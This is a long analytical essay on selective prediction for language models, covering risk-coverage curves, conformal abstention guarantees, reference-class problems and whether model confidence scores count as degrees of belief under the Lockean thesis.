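A cutoff of 0.75 gives five answers. Their chances of being wrong are 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, which add up to 0.52 expected errors, a selective risk of 10.4%. A cutoff of 0.55 gives seven answers and a selective risk of 17.4%. Plotting the last column against coverage produces the risk-coverage curve. The curve rises throughout in this example because each new answer is less likely to be right than the ones before it. It rises slowly because selective risk is an average, so the seventh answer, which has a 40% chance of being wrong, raises it only from 13.7% to 17.4%.

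The system answers everything at one end of the curve and must never be wrong at the other, which in this example means a cutoff above 0.98 and no answers. El-Yaniv and Wiener studied the error-free end in an idealized setting, where one of the learner's candidate rules labels every input correctly. Such a learner can avoid all errors by labelling an input only when all the rules that fit its training examples agree on the label. If there are finitely many rules, the share of inputs it rejects shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate. If there are infinitely many, it may have to reject everything, even when each rule simply draws a line between two classes.

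*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes two ways to choose an intermediate cutoff. An engineer can set a maximum selective risk and look for the highest coverage, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. For example, if a clerk has time to look up only three of the ten birthplaces, the system must answer the other seven, and the lowest error rate it can expect on those is 17.4%.

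### Average error and the threshold on each claim

Suppose a manager wants as many answers as possible, with at most 20% of them wrong. The system can give seven, because the eighth would raise the selective risk to 21.5%. A Lockean threshold of 0.80 tolerates a 20% chance of error in each answer, so it permits only five and excludes the one at 0.60 that the manager's limit allows.

Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, score each answer relative to the error limit. With a limit of 20%, a correct answer scores −0.2 and a wrong one 0.8, and the system keeps to the limit exactly when the expected total is zero or less. An answer with a 0.98 probability of being correct lowers the expected total by 0.18. The next three lower it by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, bringing it to −0.48, and the answer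 at 0.80 doesn't change it. The answers at 0.70 and 0.60 add 0.10 and 0.20, which raises the total to −0.18. Including the answer at 0.50 would add another 0.30 and put the system over the limit.

So whether the system may give an answer depends on which other questions people ask. If people ask ten more easy questions, each with a score of 0.98, the same limit permits all twenty answers, at an expected selective risk of 16.1%. The system may now give the answer it scores at 0.30, although nothing about that question has changed.

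This would be a very strange norm for belief. Someone who allowed herself one false belief in five could believe three truisms and also believe both that a coin will land heads and that it will land tails, since exactly one of her five beliefs would be false. The Lockean thesis with a threshold of 0.80 forbids both beliefs about the coin, however many truisms she believes.

A limit on average error is reasonable when the same person or institution bears all the errors. A library that publishes machine-written labels for its old photographs might promise that 95% of the labels are right, and it may not matter much which ones are wrong. A threshold on each answer makes more sense when the answers go to different people or guide separate decisions. A patient who asks one question is not helped by the system's correct answers to other patients' easy questions.

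*Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) gives another reason to prefer an error limit: in many applications, nobody can put sensible figures on the costs. Its example is the cost of an autopilot's decision to hand back control. This is a fair point, but a limit on average error still implies a judgment about costs without stating it. By the formula for the cutoff, giving the answer at 0.60 is worthwhile only if a wrong answer is at most 1.5 times as bad as a right one is good, which the manager who chose 20% may not have meant to accept.

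### When answering beats saying nothing

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* scores replies using a threshold *t*. A correct answer earns 1 − *t*, a wrong answer loses *t*, and an abstention earns 0. This is the scoring rule of Kalai and colleagues multiplied by 1 − *t*, so *t* = 0.75 corresponds to their penalty of 3.

Suppose a system gets *C* questions right and *E* wrong out of *N*. Its total score is

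(1 − *t*)*C* − *tE* = *C* − *t*(*C* + *E*).

*C* + *E* is the number of given answers. Dividing by *N* and taking out the coverage, (*C* + *E*)/*N*, leaves

score per question = coverage × (accuracy on answered questions − *t*).

A policy that never answers scores zero, so a system does better than that only if its accuracy on the questions it answers is higher than *t*. Higher coverage at the same accuracy increases the gain if accuracy is above *t* and the loss if it is below.

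With *t* = 0.80, giving five of the ten answers scores 0.5 × (0.896 − 0.80), or 0.048 per question. Giving seven scores 0.018, giving eight scores −0.012 and giving all ten scores −0.102. The manager's 20% limit is therefore equivalent to requiring that the score for *t* = 0.80 not fall below zero. A system that maximizes coverage under this limit gives seven answers and loses most of the score it had after five. A system with a cutoff of 0.80 stops at five, where the score is highest. A system can beat the baseline while giving some answers that it should have withheld, so beating it is a fairly weak test.

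### Ranking and calibration

Halving all ten scores, so that they run from 0.49 down to 0.15, keeps their order, so the system can still reach every point on its old risk-coverage curve. But a cutoff of 0.75 now blocks every answer, and an engineer who wants the five safest answers has to lower it to 0.375. The shape of the curve depends on how the scores rank the answers, while calibration determines where on the curve a particular cutoff falls.

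The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as one half. A score that ranks answers no better than chance has an AUROC of 0.5. Suppose the answers at 0.70, 0.40 and 0.30 are wrong and the other seven are right. The right answer has the higher score in 19 of the 21 possible pairs of one right and one wrong answer. In the other two pairs, the right answers at 0.60 and 0.50 score below the wrong answer at 0.70. The AUROC is therefore 19/21, or about 0.90.

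An AUROC can also be far below 0.5. Cacioli (2026), in *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals*, gave 524 test items to each of 20 models and asked them whether they would keep or withdraw each answer and whether they would bet on it. DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.031. Only 25.3% of the answers it kept were correct, compared with 98.6% of those it withdrew, and its accuracy fell from 85.3% at full coverage to 11.3% on the tenth of answers with the highest confidence scores. These scores are still very informative, since reversing them would make the ranking almost perfect. The model may have treated the options the wrong way round.

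*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* shows how much calibration can matter when the ranking stays fixed. The experiment tested the open model Qwen3-14B on 2,000 TriviaQA questions, with P(True) as the confidence score. Recalibrating on 500 other questions left the AUROC at 0.779. Averaged over cutoffs of 0.65 and 0.85, coverage fell from 71.0% to 20.2%, and the share of given answers that were wrong fell from 35.7% to 23.0%. The average score per question rose from −0.075, which is worse than abstaining on every question, to 0.024.

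Recalibration of this kind cannot improve the curve itself. Rabanser and Papernot (2025) point out in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* that any correction that preserves the order of the scores accepts the same answers at each level of coverage. They compare real systems with a perfect ordering, in which every right answer comes before every wrong one. If seven out of ten answers are right, a perfect ordering lets through no errors until coverage passes 70%. In their tests on images, a standard calibration method made the scores match actual accuracy more closely but hardly narrowed the gap between the real and perfect orderings. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed it most, because this changed which images came first.

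The two rules therefore require different things of a confidence score. Someone who only wants to limit average error can rank the answers by score and find the cutoff by trial on questions with known answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv accordingly ask for a score that ranks answers coherently, whether or not it is a true probability. The Lockean thesis depends on the actual value of a credence, because a credence that is merely higher than most of a person's others does not give them a reason to believe something.

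### Choosing the cutoff from data

A cutoff found by trial may look good on one sample by luck. Geifman and El-Yaniv addressed this problem for image classifiers in 2017. Their user sets a maximum error rate and a small acceptable probability of exceeding it. The algorithm sorts a sample of labelled images by score and tries a series of cutoffs, halving the search range each time. For each cutoff, it calculates from the errors in the sample how high the true error rate could plausibly be, and compares that figure with the user's maximum.

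On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, their network got about 6.5% wrong when it labelled everything. With an error limit of 1% and a 0.1% chance of exceeding it, the network labelled 78.6% of the test images and got 0.92% of those wrong. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, a limit of 2% cut coverage to 21%. The guarantee applies to the average error over accepted images drawn from the same source as the sample, not to any single image. Conformal methods offer related guarantees.

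Without such a margin, choosing the loosest cutoff that satisfies the constraint on the sample can fail. Wang and colleagues construct a case in which an earlier method that does this exceeds its limit on new questions. Selective risk can rise and fall as the cutoff moves, so the loosest cutoff that passes may pass only because of a lucky run of correct answers.

With language models, there can also be a limit to how far a stricter cutoff reduces error. Suppose the score is agreement among sampled answers, and 40 of 100 questions get perfect agreement, but 8 of those 40 answers are wrong. The strictest usable cutoff then has a selective risk of 20%, and the only way to go lower is to answer nothing. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, found such limits in practice. They tested four models with 3 to 8 billion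 parameters on three sets of 1,000 questions. One of their scores, semantic entropy, measures how much the meanings of ten sampled answers vary. They chose the loosest cutoff that met a target error rate on 150 questions and checked it on another 150.

For Ministral 8B on a set of biomedical questions, semantic entropy had a respectable AUROC of 0.811, but none of the entropy-based scores could bring the error rate below 15% without giving up nearly all coverage. Cutoffs tuned to strict targets missed them by a wide margin. Lower error rates became achievable with the addition of a second score, from a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer would be correct. The models and samples were small, and Phillips and colleagues caution that larger models may fail differently. Still, the result is a good reason not to rely on AUROC alone, because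 it averages over all pairs of answers, while a strict cutoff depends only on the few ranked highest.

The apparent size of an improvement also depends on where along the curve it is measured. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compared confidence scores for the model Qwen-7B on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Replacing a score based on average token likelihood with the model's own check of its answer reduced the error rate at 80% coverage from 36.9% to 27.1%. When error was limited to 10%, the same change raised coverage from 0.9% to 46.3%. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, the self-check reduced error at 80% coverage only from 44.4% to 39.5%, and a summed likelihood score did better, at 37.5%.

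### One cutoff for different topics and groups

A single cutoff can produce a much higher error rate on some kinds of question than on others, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. Suppose five of the ten birthplace questions are about European mathematicians, with scores of 0.98, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.50, and five are about Asian mathematicians, with scores of 0.85, 0.80, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30. With a cutoff of 0.75, the system answers three of the European questions with a selective risk of 5.7%, and two of the Asian ones with a selective risk of 17.5%.

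The manager's 20% limit on the overall error rate allows one group's expected error rate to exceed 20% if another group's lower rate offsets it. Of the seven answers the limit permits, the four about Europeans have an expected error rate of about 12%, and the three about Asians have a rate of 25%. A threshold of 0.80 on each answer does better if the scores are calibrated within each group, because it keeps every group's expected error rate at or below 20%.

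That condition often fails. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, a cutoff of 0.65 should leave at most 35% of given answers wrong. With the same calibrated filter, the error rate among given answers was 23.0% on TriviaQA, the source of the calibration questions, but 63.2% on NQ-Open, a set of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Some of the NQ-Open errors may be due to the grading, which counted an answer as correct only if it exactly matched a listed one. A later check of 75 responses to NQ-Open questions found 19 that had been wrongly marked as errors, though the sample was not designed to estimate how common such mistakes are.

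Ranking can vary between topics too. In Cacioli's data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had an AUROC of 0.965 on items testing executive function but 0.485 on items about planning ahead, where its confidence was no better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. However, the model was right about 93% of the time overall, and at that rate it would make only about five mistakes on the 72 planning items, so one or two answers could change the planning figure a good deal.

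Rabanser and Papernot discuss a stronger requirement called multicalibration, under which scores must match frequencies within many subgroups as well as overall. A score of 0.8 would then mean the same for every group, but the mathematicians show that the groups' error rates would still not be equal. Separate cutoffs could bring them closer. If the system answered all five questions about Europeans and only the two highest-scoring questions about Asians, the error rates would be 19.4% for Europeans and 17.5% for Asians. But it would then give an answer scored 0.50 about a European and withhold one scored 0.60 about an Asian. Equalizing error rates this way would require unequal standards of evidence, which a Lockean with one threshold for all claims could not accept.

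## What does a conformal guarantee say about a single answer?

Conformal calibration is a way of choosing a cutoff that allows for luck in the sample used to find it. It grew out of conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began developing in the late 1990s. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extended the method to any bounded measure of error that never rises as the setting gets stricter. An engineer who uses it can promise, for example, that a new question has at most a 10% chance of getting a wrong answer. This promise does not imply that a particular answer the system gives, such as "Erlangen", is at least 90% likely to be right.

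### Choosing a cutoff from 99 questions

Suppose an engineer wants an unconditional error rate of at most 10%. She has the system answer 99 questions with known answers, and records each answer's score and whether the answer is right. She then chooses the lowest cutoff for which at most nine wrong answers score above it. If the tenth-highest score among the wrong answers is 0.71, the system will answer new questions only when the score is above 0.71.

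She stops at nine because the rule adds one imaginary error for the new question, and (9 + 1)/100 = 10%. With *n* calibration questions and a limit of α, the engineer chooses the least strict cutoff for which

(wrong answers let through + 1)/(*n* + 1) ≤ α.

We can see why this works by adding the new question to the 99 and comparing the engineer's cutoff with the least strict one that lets through at most 10 wrong answers among all 100. She can't find that second cutoff, because she doesn't know whether the new answer is right. But her own cutoff is at least as strict, since it lets through at most 9 wrong answers among the 99 and the new question can add only one. With the second cutoff, at most 10 of the 100 questions get a wrong answer, and the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100. Its chance of getting a wrong answer is therefore at most 10%, and using her cutoff instead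 can't raise that chance.

The assumption that the new question is equally likely to be any of the 100 is called exchangeability. It holds if all the questions are drawn at random from one source. If the engineer calibrates on pub-quiz questions and then installs the system in a hospital, the assumption fails and the cutoff may miss its target badly.

The method assumes nothing about the scores. If they are uninformative, the system will abstain more often, but the guarantee will still hold. A valid guarantee is therefore not evidence that the scores resemble credences.

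The conformal rule's safety margin is also small, a single added error, or about one percentage point. With 99 questions, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard confidence bound, requires a margin of about 12 percentage points for 95% confidence in the error rate, which is more than the whole 10% limit. The conformal margin can be smaller because the guarantee is weaker and holds only on average over all the calibration samples the engineer might have drawn.

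### Agreement among sampled answers

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024) applied this method to Gemini Pro, a Google language model from 2023. The model answered each question once with its randomness turned off and ten more times with it on. One score, the match count, was the number of the ten extra answers that the model itself judged similar to the first. To get another score, the expected match count, the researchers asked the model in a single prompt how many of the ten matched, then averaged the possible replies, weighted by their token probabilities. They compared both scores with the log-probability of the first answer.

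The experiments used 1,000 TriviaQA questions and 4,000 puzzles from the Temporal Sequences set. One puzzle asks when Jennifer could have gone to the library, given where other people saw her during the day. The table shows average results with the largest calibration samples, 800 questions for TriviaQA and 3,200 for the puzzles. The last column can be calculated from the two before it.

| Questions and limit | Score | Wrong answers, share of all questions | Abstentions | Wrong answers, share of given answers |
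|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, 10% | Expected match count | 8.2% | 11.7% | 9.3% |
| Puzzles, 10% | Log-probability | 8.4% | 21.9% | 10.8% |
| Puzzles, 5% | Expected match count | 3.5% | 33.1% | 5.2% |
| Puzzles, 5% | Log-probability | 3.8% | 61.4% | 9.8% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Expected match count | 7.1% | 65.3% | 20.5% |
| TriviaQA, 10% | Log-probability | 6.2% | 54.4% | 13.6% |

All six unconditional error rates are within their limits. On the puzzles, agreement reduced coverage much less than log-probability did. Answers there were often long, and the probability of an exact string is a poor guide to whether it is correct. On TriviaQA, log-probability did better. The plain match count did worst there, and with 300 or more calibration questions and a 10% limit, the system abstained on every question. Presumably, even the answers that all ten samples matched included too many wrong ones.

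Small calibration samples can also prevent a system from answering. With a 5% limit and 15 calibration puzzles, the system abstained every time because the imaginary error alone contributes 1/16, or 6.25%. With 20 puzzles, it began to answer.

The guarantee depends on how accurately the answers are graded. Gemini Pro also judged whether the answers to the puzzles matched the reference answers. From a hand check of 100 examples, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues conclude that the measured error rate could be up to 5 percentage points too low. In the worst case, the 3.5% in the table would be 8.5%, which is over the 5% limit.

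### Limiting errors among given answers

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* that the useful figure is the probability that an answer is correct given that the system gave one, because users can see whether it has answered. This seems right, but the argument with the 100 questions does not apply here, because it requires that a stricter cutoff never increase the loss. A stricter cutoff can't add wrong answers, so the unconditional error rate can't go up, but selective risk can. If a system gives ten answers and nine are right, its selective risk is 10%. If a stricter cutoff then withholds five of the right answers, one of the remaining five is wrong, and the risk is 20%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that, for losses that can rise in this way, their procedure may exceed its limit by almost any amount the loss allows.

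Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, derives a weaker guarantee for selective classification. It depends on how many places in the ranking of scores the cutoff can move when one question is removed from the data. With 99 calibration questions, a 10% error limit and a largest move that averages two places, the guarantee loosens by 2 × 0.9 × 2/100, or 3.6 percentage points. The answers given would be right at least 86.4% of the time, instead of at least 90%. The cutoff should move little if the scores rank answers reasonably well, but the engineer has to estimate the movement, and the estimate can be wrong.

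Other methods limit the engineer's choice of cutoff. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) restricts her to a fixed list of cutoffs. The risk can still exceed the limit, but the possible excess roughly halves when she quadruples the number of calibration questions. Wang and colleagues start with a cutoff that separate data have shown to be safe and loosen it by only a limited number of places. Lin and Dong (2026), in *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering*, accept a cutoff only if every stricter candidate also satisfies the constraint. Their guarantee holds only as the size of the calibration sample approaches infinity. With a 15% target for selective risk, they report a risk of 14.3% on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, while keeping 46.2% of answers, and 13.8% on the medical questions of MedMCQA, while keeping 58.7%.

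Xu and colleagues bound the probability of a correct answer using how often the model is right overall, how often it answers, and what share of its right answers pass the cutoff. With their confidence score, which uses changes in the model's internal representations, an average of 75.0% of given answers were correct across six datasets. However, their derivation treats the share of right answers in the calibration sample as the exact probability that a new answer is right. If 60 of 100 sample answers are right, the true rate could easily be 55%, so the bound is less secure than they claim.

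If a model's error rate μ exceeds the limit α, no choice of score can avoid abstention. Kotte proved that the system must abstain on at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of questions when α limits selective risk, the error rate among answered questions, as *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports. With μ = 30% and α = 10%, the minimum is 22%, which the system reaches only if every answer it withholds is wrong. If α instead limits the unconditional error rate, which counts wrong answers given as a share of all questions, the same reasoning gives a minimum of μ − α, or 20%.

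These methods all need the new questions to resemble the calibration questions. *Online Conformal Abstention Under Adversarial Bandit Feedback* (2025) instead adjusts the rule as questions arrive, and it allows for an adversary choosing them. Strict control of selective risk is generally impossible in that setting, so the aim is to make the total excess grow more slowly than the number of questions.

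### Prediction sets as disjunctions

A conformal method can also return a set of possible answers. The engineer records the score of the correct answer to each of 99 questions and chooses the highest cutoff that excludes the correct answer on at most 9 of them. For a new question, the set contains every candidate that scores at or above that cutoff, and it has at least a 90% chance of including the correct answer. If the cutoff is 0.08 and the candidates for Noether's birthplace are Erlangen at 0.82, Göttingen at 0.11 and Munich at 0.05, the set is Erlangen and Göttingen.

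One could read this set as belief in the disjunction that Noether was born in Erlangen or Göttingen. If the scores were credences, someone who took the two cities to be exclusive alternatives would have a credence of 0.93 in the disjunction. With a Lockean threshold of 0.9, that person should believe the disjunction without believing either part. A set with one member is an ordinary answer, and a set containing every candidate is close to suspending judgement. Phillips and colleagues mention a related method by Mohri and Hashimoto, which makes a claim less specific until it meets a correctness guarantee. Replacing "Erlangen" with "Bavaria" is much like adding every other Bavarian town to the set. Conformal methods can also remove doubtful claims from a long answer.

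But a prediction set does not always match what a Lockean would believe. Suppose two candidates score 0.35 and 0.30, and all the others score below the cutoff of 0.08. The set contains those two, although their scores add up to only 0.65. If no candidate reaches the cutoff, the set is empty, and the claim that it contains the correct answer is a contradiction, which a Lockean never believes. The 90% is a success rate across all sets, and some sets are much more likely than others to contain the correct answer.

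Xu and colleagues explain that prediction sets are also hard to use with open questions, because a correct answer can be worded in too many ways to score them all. Some methods sample a list of candidates instead. If the correct answer appears in the sample for only 85% of questions, sets drawn from those samples can't contain it for 90% of questions.

### What the guarantee averages over

The abstention guarantee limits the average error rate over all questions, including those the system declines. Suppose a system answers only one question in ten and is always wrong when it answers. Its error rate over all questions is 10%, so it meets the 10% limit, yet nobody should believe its answers. The TriviaQA result is a milder case, with an error rate of 7.1% over all questions but about 20% over the questions it answered. A Lockean with a threshold of 0.9 therefore could not believe each answer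 just because the system meets the 10% limit.

The guarantee also averages over calibration samples. A cutoff whose true unconditional error rate is exactly 10% lets through an average of 9.9 wrong answers on 99 questions, but by chance it lets through 9 or fewer in about 46% of samples. In those samples, the engineer would choose this cutoff or a looser one, and the system's true error rate would be 10% or more. Even a cutoff with a true rate of 15% would meet that limit of 9 in about 6% of samples. The guarantee still holds because other samples lead to stricter cutoffs than necessary.

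Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also test methods that limit the chance of drawing a bad calibration sample. These methods need a larger margin, but with thousands of calibration questions the better ones lose almost no extra coverage. Wang and colleagues' method can certify its safe starting point with high probability, but its final error limit still holds only on average over the samples used to loosen the cutoff.

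### From a frequency to a credence

The philosopher Henry Kyburg held that all probabilities come from known frequencies. If 90% of the balls in an urn are red, and someone knows nothing else about the ball she has drawn, the probability that it is red is 0.9. This step from a frequency in a class to a probability for one member is called direct inference. Kyburg also thought people could accept a statement as if it were certain once its probability exceeded a chosen level, which is close to the Lockean claim that high enough confidence is sufficient for belief.

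Everything belongs to many classes, often with different frequencies, so someone has to decide which class to use. Kyburg's answer to this reference-class problem was to use the most specific class for which one has suitable frequency information.

Before a question arrives, the engineer knows only that it comes from the same source as the others. If at most 10% of such questions get a wrong answer, she can reasonably have a credence of at most 0.1 that this one will. Once the system answers "Erlangen", she knows that the question belongs to the narrower class of answered questions, where errors may be much more common. If she also knows that 82% of answers with scores near 0.82, like this one, are right, then by Kyburg's rule her credence that it is right should be 0.82. The conformal guarantee helped her choose a policy, but it no longer matters for this answer.

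Her calibration sample raises the same problem, because the guarantee describes what happens over many samples and she has only one. Kyburg allowed direct inference after the data have been collected, so he could let her apply the general rate to her own cutoff as long as she has no better information. If a fresh test then finds that 14% of questions get wrong answers, she should use that rate instead.

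Direct inference also requires the case to be a random member of its class. For Kyburg, this mainly meant not knowing of any bias, but Isaac Levi thought that a claim about chance needs positive knowledge, such as knowledge of a physical symmetry. An engineer who drew her calibration and test questions at random from one list has that kind of knowledge. Someone who assumes that next month's users will resemble last month's usually just doesn't know of any difference between them. Levi's standard seems better here, because exchangeability is a strong assumption and what people ask often changes without anyone noticing.

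Sometimes no class is clearly the right one. Suppose 90% of answers with scores near 0.82 are right, but only 40% of answers about birthplaces are, and nobody has checked how often answers in both classes are right. Neither class contains the other, so neither is more specific. Kyburg's probabilities are intervals, and here he might give 0.4 to 0.9. A Lockean threshold of 0.75 lies inside that interval, so the Lockean thesis does not settle whether to believe "Erlangen". If someone then checked the birthplace answers with scores near 0.82 and found that 85% were right, we would use that class instead of the other two.

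### Guarantees for narrower groups

Engineers can respond to the reference-class problem by giving each group of questions its own guarantee. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) arranges questions in a tree, with all questions at the top, subjects below, and levels of difficulty within each subject. The method looks for a cutoff for each group that keeps its selective risk within the limit, and divides the permitted chance of failure among the groups so that all the guarantees hold at once. When the mix of groups changed, selective risk under a single overall cutoff exceeded the limit in up to 47% of trials. On ARC-Challenge, risk under the separate cutoffs exceeded it in none of 500 trials for two of the three models.

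This reduced coverage by 22 to 37 percentage points. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test, models either abstained on everything or still exceeded the limit for some group. The choice of groups also mattered. When Salem and colleagues removed the difficulty levels on ARC-Challenge, the failure rate returned to 11%, about the same as with one overall cutoff. The method therefore helps only if someone has identified the groups that differ.

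Each group also needs its own data. To be 95% sure that selective risk is at most 10%, an engineer needs at least 29 given answers, all correct. If five groups share the 5% chance of failure equally, each group needs at least 44. Salem and colleagues leave out groups with fewer than 30 calibration questions. A more specific class is a better basis for a credence about one answer, but it provides fewer cases for estimating the frequency, and the class that contains only the question about Noether provides none.

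A tree avoids the hardest cases because its groups are nested, so one class is always more specific than another. But the procedure does not always follow Kyburg's rule. A chemistry question that fails the chemistry cutoff can still get an answer if it passes the cutoff for all the questions that the narrower groups left unanswered. The error limit may hold for that leftover class as a whole even if the chemistry answers in it are wrong more often than it allows. If the engineer knows how often those chemistry answers are wrong, Kyburg would have her use that figure.

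## Are confidence scores degrees of belief?

The Lockean thesis explains belief in terms of credence. If the 0.82 attached to "Erlangen" is not a credence, the thesis does not apply to the model that produced it, however well the cutoff works.

We can reasonably require a number to meet three conditions before we treat it as a credence. It should be calibrated. It should cohere with the numbers for related claims, so that the probabilities of a claim and its negation sum to 1. And it should help guide what the system does, such as which bets it accepts.

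Of these demands, the guiding role seems closest to what makes something a credence, while calibration and coherence mostly show how good a credence it is. A gambler who always overrates his favourite horse still has credences that explain his bets, even though they are badly calibrated. A printed table of survival rates can be perfectly calibrated and coherent without believing anything. Some coherence is still necessary, because if a system's numbers for related claims were inconsistent enough, we could not say which credences it had.

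### From token probabilities to credences

A next-token probability measures how likely a piece of text is to come next. A model might give "Erlangen" a probability of only 0.3 after the words "Noether was born in". This needn't indicate doubt about her birthplace, since the sentence could also correctly continue with "1882" or "Bavaria".

*Are language models rational?*, by the philosopher Thomas Hofweber and three computer scientists, gets from tokens to claims with its yes-or-no method. In full, the method adds up the probabilities of all the replies that assent, including "yeah" and "I couldn't agree more", and does the same for the replies that dissent. The model's credence is then

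assent / (assent + dissent).

Suppose the question is whether Noether was born in Erlangen. "Yes" has a probability of 0.54 and other ways of agreeing have 0.06, totaling 0.60. "No" has 0.12 and other ways of disagreeing have 0.03, totaling 0.15. The remaining 0.25 goes to replies that avoid the question. The credence is 0.60/0.75, or 0.80. Counting only "yes" and "no" gives a quick approximation, 0.54/0.66, or about 0.82. With a Lockean threshold of 0.75, the model should believe the claim on either calculation, although the raw probability of "yes" is well below 0.75.

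The formula gives a credence only if the model has beliefs. Hofweber and colleagues argue that falsity alone makes a belief defective, whereas the internal states of a model trained only to predict text function properly whenever they predict the text, true or not. They conclude that such a model generally has no beliefs, but might acquire them through further training that rewards truthful answers. They admit that human raters can reward only answers that seem true to the raters. They also limit the formula to beliefs that a model reveals in its answers, because the formula would give the wrong result for a model that lies.

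Coherence is not part of their definition. A model could have a credence of 0.7 in a claim and 0.6 in its negation, and these would be real but irrational credences. They explain why with an argument by the philosopher James Joyce. The inaccuracy of a credence is its squared distance from 1 if the claim is true and from 0 if it is false. If the claim is true, the model's total inaccuracy is 0.3² + 0.6², or 0.45. If it is false, the total is 0.7² + 0.4², or 0.65. Credences of 0.55 and 0.45, which sum to 1, would give totals of 0.405 and 0.605. They are more accurate in both cases, so a model that aims at truth has a reason to be coherent.

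### Doubts about the measurements

In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) argue that researchers who attribute confidence to a model generally mean it literally. Many of these researchers want models to report their own confidence honestly, and they recognize that a model could produce calibrated figures just by imitating a well-calibrated person. This is a problem only if the figures are supposed to match some confidence the model actually has.

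The attributions could still be false. Keeling and Street think language models plausibly have credences but find the evidence inconclusive. A separate program can use a model's internal activity to predict better than chance whether a statement is true. This suggests that the model holds some information about truth, but not that it stores a degree of confidence for each claim.

They also reject the ratio of assent to assent plus dissent, because it ignores replies like "probably", "perhaps" and "unlikely". Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.09, "no" 0.01 and "probably" 0.90. The ratio is 0.9, even though the model would say only "probably" nine times out of ten. Hofweber and colleagues deliberately exclude replies that express a degree of certainty, so that they can check separately whether a model's stated confidence matches its credence. That aim is sensible, but in a case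 like this one, the exclusion discards most of the evidence about how confident the model is. Including "probably" is also difficult, because there is no obvious way to combine the word's probability with the degree of confidence it expresses. Any formula of this kind also has to favour one wording of the question, because rewording it can change the model's probabilities.

Agreement among sampled answers depends on the user's settings, including the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of tokens is. Suppose a model must answer "yes" or "no" and says "yes" 82% of the time at a temperature of 1. At 0.5 it would say "yes" about 95% of the time, and at 2 about 68%. With a cutoff of 0.75, raising the temperature to 2 could turn an answer into an abstention, but a belief should not depend on the temperature setting. Keeling and Street suggest using a temperature of 1, the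 usual value in training, and sampling from all the possible tokens. Even then, they see no established reason why the frequencies should match the model's credences.

Their objection to confidence stated in words seems weaker. They point out that the model picks its figure partly at random, so any single report may be wrong. But people's reports vary too, and a noisy measurement can still be informative if repeated enough times.

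### Before and after answering

Unlike the ratio, which concerns a claim about Noether, P(True) concerns whether an answer is correct. A model can also estimate its chance of success before answering. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), an early study of these scores, Kadavath and colleagues examined P(True) and trained models to predict, from the question alone, whether they would answer correctly.

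The two scores should be related. Suppose a model will answer "Erlangen" with probability 0.8 and "Munich" with probability 0.2. Its credence that its answer is right will be 0.82 if it answers "Erlangen" and 0.05 if it answers "Munich". Before it answers, its credence that it will be right should therefore be 0.8 × 0.82 + 0.2 × 0.05, or about 0.67. A system that applies a cutoff of 0.75 at this stage will abstain. If it applies the cutoff after the model has produced "Erlangen", it will give the answer.

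Only the later score concerns a particular birthplace. Someone could be confident that she will recognize the right city on a list before she has any belief about which city it is. A high score before answering could therefore support the belief that the model can answer the question, but not the belief that Noether came from Erlangen.

Reasoning can also change the score. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) had two models write several passages of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each passage. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from which passage the model had written. So it may be better to attribute a credence to a model at a particular point in a conversation than to the model in general.

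### Two scores and two sets of beliefs

The choice of score can change which claims a Lockean would say the model should believe. In this invented example, the threshold is 0.75.

| Claim | Yes-no ratio | Stated probability | Scores above 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noether was born in Erlangen | 0.82 | 0.95 | Both |
| Gauss was born in Brunswick | 0.93 | 0.70 | Ratio only |
| Euler was born in Basel | 0.71 | 0.90 | Stated only |
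| Ramanujan was born in Erode | 0.64 | 0.85 | Stated only |

The model should believe the claims about Noether and Gauss if its credence is the ratio, but the claims about Noether, Euler and Ramanujan if its credence is the stated probability. Using different cutoffs for the two scores would not solve the problem, because the claim about Gauss ranks highest on the ratio and lowest on the stated probability. Such disagreement is realistic. Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues found that stated and token-based confidence correlate only weakly, although both predict when a model abstains.

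In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) tested the open model Qwen3.8-27B on 160 items, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For most items, the question was whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it, or does neither. They asked the model whether each label applied and, separately, whether it did not apply, which produced 480 pairs of a claim and its negation.

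| Measure | Yes-no ratio | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the pair's sum from 1 | 0.293 | 0.122 |
| Pairs with both scores below 0.5 | 196 | 10 |
| Pairs with both scores above 0.5 | 4 | 47 |

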